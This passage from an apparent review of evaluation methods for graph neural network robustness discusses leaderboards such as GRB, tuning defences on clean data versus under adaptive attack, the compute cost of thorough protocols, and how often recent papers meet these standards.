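Leaderboards make strong baselines easy to find, and their organisers can require submitters to report more than a test result. The Open Graph Benchmark, for example, also requires validation scores, the number of parameters and details of tuning. A robustness leaderboard can also change as attacks improve. When someone submits a stronger attack to GRB, older defences can fall in the rankings.

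However, a single ranking needs a rule for combining results, and the choice of rule can change the order. GRB's rankings differ between datasets. In the tests by Ngo and colleagues, Nettack's average rank among seven attacks was 1.6 on homophilous graphs but 5.5 on heterophilous ones, so its overall rank would depend on how many graphs of each kind the benchmark contained. Ngo and colleagues say they do not intend to rank attacks.

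Separate scores are harder to read and make it easier for authors to emphasise a favourable one. A reasonable compromise is a public leaderboard with a column for each dataset and threat model, showing the lowest accuracy found so far. Readers could sort by the column that matches their use.

### Who should try to break a defence, and how should one tune it?

Mujkanovic and colleagues place the burden of proof on whoever proposes a defence. Otherwise, untested claims accumulate and a few specialists have to examine them years later. But proposers have little incentive to find an attack that breaks their own defence. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* invites submissions of both attacks and defences, which gives outsiders some credit for breaking a defence, but they may never attack an obscure one. The two approaches work better together. A benchmark could require a serious attack by the proposer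 before accepting a defence, and the released code and models would make it easier for others to try further attacks.

Ngo and colleagues choose hyperparameters by accuracy on clean validation data, because defenders usually don't know which attack is coming. This rule is simple and realistic, but it can be unfair to defences with adjustable strength. For example, if a stricter edge filter lowers accuracy by half a point on the clean graph but raises it by ten points under attack, a defender who tunes on clean data will reject the stricter filter.

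Mujkanovic and colleagues instead tuned for accuracy under adaptive attack, and also ran the untuned versions to check that the tuning had helped. A defence tuned against one attack may overfit to that attack. An author can reduce this risk by attacking only validation nodes during tuning, tuning the GCN in the same way, and using at least one different attack in the final test. Results from clean tuning are still worth reporting, since many users will tune that way.

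### The cost

A full protocol takes a lot of compute. Ngo and colleagues needed about 453,000 training runs. Their poisoning tests retrain the model for every target, so testing one attack on one model at a single budget takes 750 retrainings (five splits × three runs × 50 targets). They stopped any experiment that took longer than 120 hours, and on ogbn-arxiv only three of the attacks and two of the models finished in that time.

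Strong attacks can also be slow on large graphs. On GRB's version of Reddit, a network with 233,000 nodes, TDGIA took almost two hours to attack the full test set, while random injection took ten seconds. Mujkanovic and colleagues could reproduce most of their experiments within a few hours on older graphics cards, but those involving ProGNN and GRAND took several days of computing.

Evaluations that need a lot of compute push researchers towards small datasets and may shut out groups with little hardware. But when researchers skip the compute-heavy steps, others build on defences that don't work. Kurashkin and colleagues say their checklist adds negligible overhead. This is true of disclosing seeds, splits and tuning budgets, but not of tuning every baseline equally.

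Running the simple and transferred attacks first saves some computation, since many defences will fail them. Tuning tools that abandon poor configurations early save more. If computing time is still short, testing fewer datasets thoroughly and limiting the claim to those makes more sense than running weak attacks on many.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Few papers meet even the statistical requirements. Kurashkin and colleagues found that only two of the 25 methodologically central studies in their review used a formal significance test to compare methods. In their 2026 comparison of graph foundation models, Platonov and colleagues report that papers still evaluate these newer models "in widely different ways".

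Each of the robustness papers from these years follows some of the steps. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested EvA on unseen nodes and five splits, with an MLP for comparison. Ngo and colleagues tuned their models and released their code and splits, but did not require unseen test nodes or adaptive attacks. The study of language-model features under poisoning used neither adaptive attacks nor an MLP baseline. In late 2026, Wang and colleagues reported no standard deviations for their strongest test of RGDM, and Mafi and colleagues still used the fixed Planetoid split.
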